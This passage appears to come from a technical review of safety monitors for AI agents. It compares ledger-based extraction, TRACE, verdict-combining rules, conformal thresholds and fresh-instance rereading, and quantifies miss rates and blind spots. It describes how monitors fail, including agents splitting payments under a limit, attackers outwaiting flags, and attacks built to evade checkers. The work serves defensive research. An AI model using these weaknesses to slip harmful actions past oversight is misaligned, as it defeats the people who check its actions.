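### Separating extraction from judgment

Yang and colleagues tested a two-stage method on the simulated payment task, where ordinary monitors had become suspicious of harmless transcripts. Their ledger-based monitoring works as follows:

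1. A model reads the whole transcript. Its prompt describes it as a log parser or a similar tool and gives it one thing to check, such as whether a payment went to the right address.
2. It writes a ledger, a short structured record of what it found. For the address check, this includes the task and the exact recipient in the agent's tool call.
3. A separate model call sees only the ledger and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

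Without the ledger, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave malicious and harmless transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens almost equal scores on average. With it, the average scores differed by more than 1.5 points for most of the four kinds of violation. The method helped all seven Claude models with violations of an explicit restriction, such as paying from a forbidden budget, but the weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex checks.

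This is good evidence for extracting facts first, but weaker evidence for leaving out verdicts. Three of the four ledgers end with "PASS" or "FAIL", and the scoring instructions tie a pass to a score of 1 and a failure to 4 or 5. In those cases, the second model largely converts the first model's verdict into a number. If the first model passes a misspelt address by mistake, the second receives that pass and cannot check it against the transcript.

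The fourth ledger covers payments that the agent has split to get around a limit. It lists the type and number of payments and each recipient and amount, but gives no verdict. The second model sometimes gave low scores because the neutral list did not indicate that anything was wrong. Three payments of $3,100 look ordinary to a judge that has not been told that a single payment of $9,500 was forbidden. A ledger without a verdict should therefore include the rule that the listed actions might have broken.

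The comparison also favoured the ledger because each extraction prompt targeted the kind of violation that the researchers had planted, while the ordinary monitor had to look for any suspicious behaviour. Some of the improvement may come from that hint. A monitor in real use would need many such prompts or a way to choose among them.

Yang and colleagues built each ledger once, after the agent had finished. A monitor that updates its ledger during a session has a harder task because it must decide what to keep before it is clear what will matter. For example, the salary table becomes important only when the agent emails the archive.

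*TRACE* (Hong, Wang et al., 2026) avoids this problem by compressing the whole transcript at the time of judgment. One model reads the transcript and produces 16 vectors, and a second model reads both the transcript and the vectors. The system is trained only on whether each complete transcript is safe, so it has to learn which details to gather.

TRACE did better than MAGE, a monitor that updates a fixed-size text memory step by step, on four safety tests. On a test of long-context safety, TRACE's score fell from about 79% to 76% as the input grew to more than 8,000 words, while MAGE's fell from about 78% to 55%. On three tests of agent safety, where both monitors used the same 8-billion-parameter model, TRACE's accuracy was 91.6%, 92.1% and 93.4%, compared with 83.1%, 90.9% and 92.6% for MAGE.

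The widening gap suggests that a step-by-step memory loses early clues, but the two systems differ in many other ways that could also explain it. An 8,000-word input is also short compared with a coding agent's transcript. Ordinary fine-tuning, with no separate compression, came within two points of TRACE on two of the three agent tests and trailed it by 11 on the third.

Replacing TRACE's learned vectors with random ones cut its accuracy by 10 to 21 points on two of the tests, so the vectors contain useful information. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that people can't read them, which makes auditing harder. But TRACE does not need to carry them forward, because a monitor could compute new vectors from the transcript at each judgment. That would remove the risk of an old mistake persisting in the vectors, but the monitor would have to reread the whole transcript each time.

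### Rules that combine verdicts

A developer can also store earlier verdicts outside the monitor and apply a fixed rule to them, as the denial counters in Codex and Claude Code do. The verdicts then affect when an alarm sounds but not how the monitor judges the next action.

One such rule requires two consecutive unsafe labels. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard that labels text one token at a time, because single labels can be noisy. The paper uses the rule to select a reasoning model's mistakes for further training, not to block live output.

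The opposite approach is to make the first unsafe label permanent. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to read another model's internal activity while that model writes a response. A single token labelled unsafe stops the response, and the researchers reason that later tokens should not turn an unsafe response back into a safe one. The training loss has three terms. The first pushes the network's predictions towards "harmless" for the first ten tokens and towards the correct label for the whole response for the last ten. The second penalizes changes in the harm score between neighbouring tokens, and the third penalizes any fall in that score.

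On one set of responses, this training raised F1 under the one-token rule from 0.51 to 0.83, while F1 based on the last token alone hardly changed (0.843 to 0.846). This is probably because the training removed brief spikes in the middle of harmless responses. But when a false alarm occurs, the loss discourages the score from coming back down, and the stopping rule makes the error final.

The table shows the drawbacks of each rule for a monitor with the first error rates Anthropic published for Claude Code's classifier, 0.4% false alarms and 17% misses. It assumes that errors are independent and that the monitor judges a session of 200 harmless actions. The last column instead covers one harmful action with harmless actions on either side.

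| Rule | Sessions with a false alarm | Harmless actions flagged per session | Lone harmful action caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag each unsafe label | 55% | 0.8 | 83% |
| Require two in a row | 0.3% | 0.003 | 0.7% |
| Keep the first flag permanently | 55% | 63 | At least 83% |

Requiring two unsafe labels in a row nearly eliminates false alarms, but the monitor then misses almost every isolated harmful action, because the next action is harmless and rarely labeled unsafe. If the harm continues, the rule only delays detection, from an average of 1.2 labels to about 2.7.

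The rule makes more sense for tokens than for actions. A harmful sentence contains many tokens, and Zhang and colleagues treat each label as a judgment on all the text so far, so a correct "unsafe" label should repeat. If an agent monitor labels the whole session in the same way, its label should stay "unsafe" after the email to the supplier, but the agent has already sent the email by the time the monitor gives the second label.

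Drift also weakens the rule. If one false alarm raises the chance of another on the next action to 50%, about 33% of harmless sessions contain two false alarms in a row, roughly a hundred times as many as with independent errors. Because the rule is meant to remove isolated errors, a developer should check that errors don't cluster before adopting it.

A monitor with a permanent flag treats every action after its first false alarm as unsafe, so its false alarms have an error persistence of 1 and it flags 63 of the 200 harmless actions on average. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, where the user loses one response and can ask again, but an agent could lose hours of work. The advantage is that a correct flag also lasts, so an attacker cannot wait for it to expire.

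A gate can instead pause at the first unsafe label and get a second judgment on the same action, much as Claude Code's two-stage classifier does. If both judgments have the same error rates and their errors are independent, requiring both labels to be "unsafe" would catch 69% of lone harmful actions, and false alarms would remain extremely rare.

### When one score is enough

A history of scores may add little if the monitor rereads the text each time. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a rule that stops a model as soon as its latest safety score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold using labelled examples and a method called conformal risk control (CRC). If $k$ of $n$ safe examples would trigger an alarm at some point, the chosen threshold is the highest one for which

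$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the false alarm rate that the developer will accept. With 199 safe examples and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them.

The alternative, e-valuator, uses the whole series of scores. At each step, it estimates how much more typical the series is of bad outputs than of good ones, and it raises the alarm when that ratio is high enough. Both methods received the same scores. Schirmer and colleagues present their results as graphs, and a summary titled *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* gives approximate detection rates at a false alarm limit of 20%:

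| Test | Latest score only | Series of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong mathematics by Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong mathematics by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% |
| Harmful responses (FineHarm) | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Harmful conversations (Anthropic's red-teaming data) | 32% | 54% |

The simple rule did as well as the series on three of the four tests and usually raised the alarm earlier, but it caught far fewer attacks in the red-teaming conversations. The scores there came from Llama Guard, which had no special training for judging unfinished conversations, and Schirmer and colleagues stress that the quality of its scores limits how good a monitor can be. When individual scores are unreliable, a series may reveal a pattern that no single score shows.

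In the tests with separate scoring models, the scorer received the whole text so far at every step, so even "one score" was based on the earlier conversation. The result therefore supports dropping old scores while keeping the earlier text, but it does not support judging each action alone.

The false alarm limit also depends on the examples resembling real use. Any low score triggers the alarm, and longer sessions have more chances to produce one, so a developer who calibrates on short sessions would need to set a new threshold for long ones.

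### Starting again with a fresh instance

A monitor that carries state can have a fresh instance of the same model judge the session again from time to time. The new instance reads the transcript without the old verdicts, scores or summaries, and the monitor then continues from the new judgment. An error in the old state lasts only until the next fresh judgment, unless the new instance makes the same mistake.

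The benefit of periodically clearing a monitor's state depends on how long errors persist. In the two-state model with a fresh error rate of 2% and an error persistence of 98%, a monitor makes about 88 errors in 200 verdicts. Clearing its state every 20 verdicts reduces this to about 33, if each fresh start removes the influence of earlier errors. With an error persistence of 50%, the same schedule reduces the total only from 7.7 to 7.3, because most errors disappear on their own within a few verdicts.

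Rereading can take a lot of computation. Suppose each of the 200 actions adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript. Reading every action once takes 400,000 tokens. A fresh reading of the whole transcript so far after every 20 actions adds 2.2 million, and rereading it at every action takes about 40 million. Reusing computation on text already processed can reduce the work, but a fresh instance must not reuse anything that depends on the old verdicts.

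Fresh readings on a fixed schedule may also come too late for a gate. A reading done after the email to the supplier has been sent can reveal the mistake but can't undo it. It would be better to trigger a fresh reading before irreversible actions, such as sending data outside the company or deleting files. In long sessions, the new instance could read a list of evidence along with the transcript, so that it is less likely to miss the harmful part.

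A fresh start does not help with mistakes that every instance makes. Suppose a monitor misses 17% of harmful actions. If the misses are random, two instances both miss an action only 2.9% of the time. But if 12% of harmful actions fall into a blind spot where the model always labels actions safe, and random misses make up the rest of the 17%, two instances both miss about 12.3%. Adding more instances cannot bring the figure below 12%, and their agreement would make the wrong verdict look more reliable than it is.

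A different model may have different blind spots. Wu and colleagues normally use different models for the agent and the checker, but they also tested their system with the same model in both roles. Against attacks designed to evade the system, using the same model reduced the lowest rate of attacks stopped or contained, across attack types, from 51% to 39%. No attack fully succeeded in either setup, partly because the system also used fixed rules that did not depend on the checker. Two models trained on similar data can still share blind spots, so a developer should measure how often both miss the same harmful action before relying on the second.
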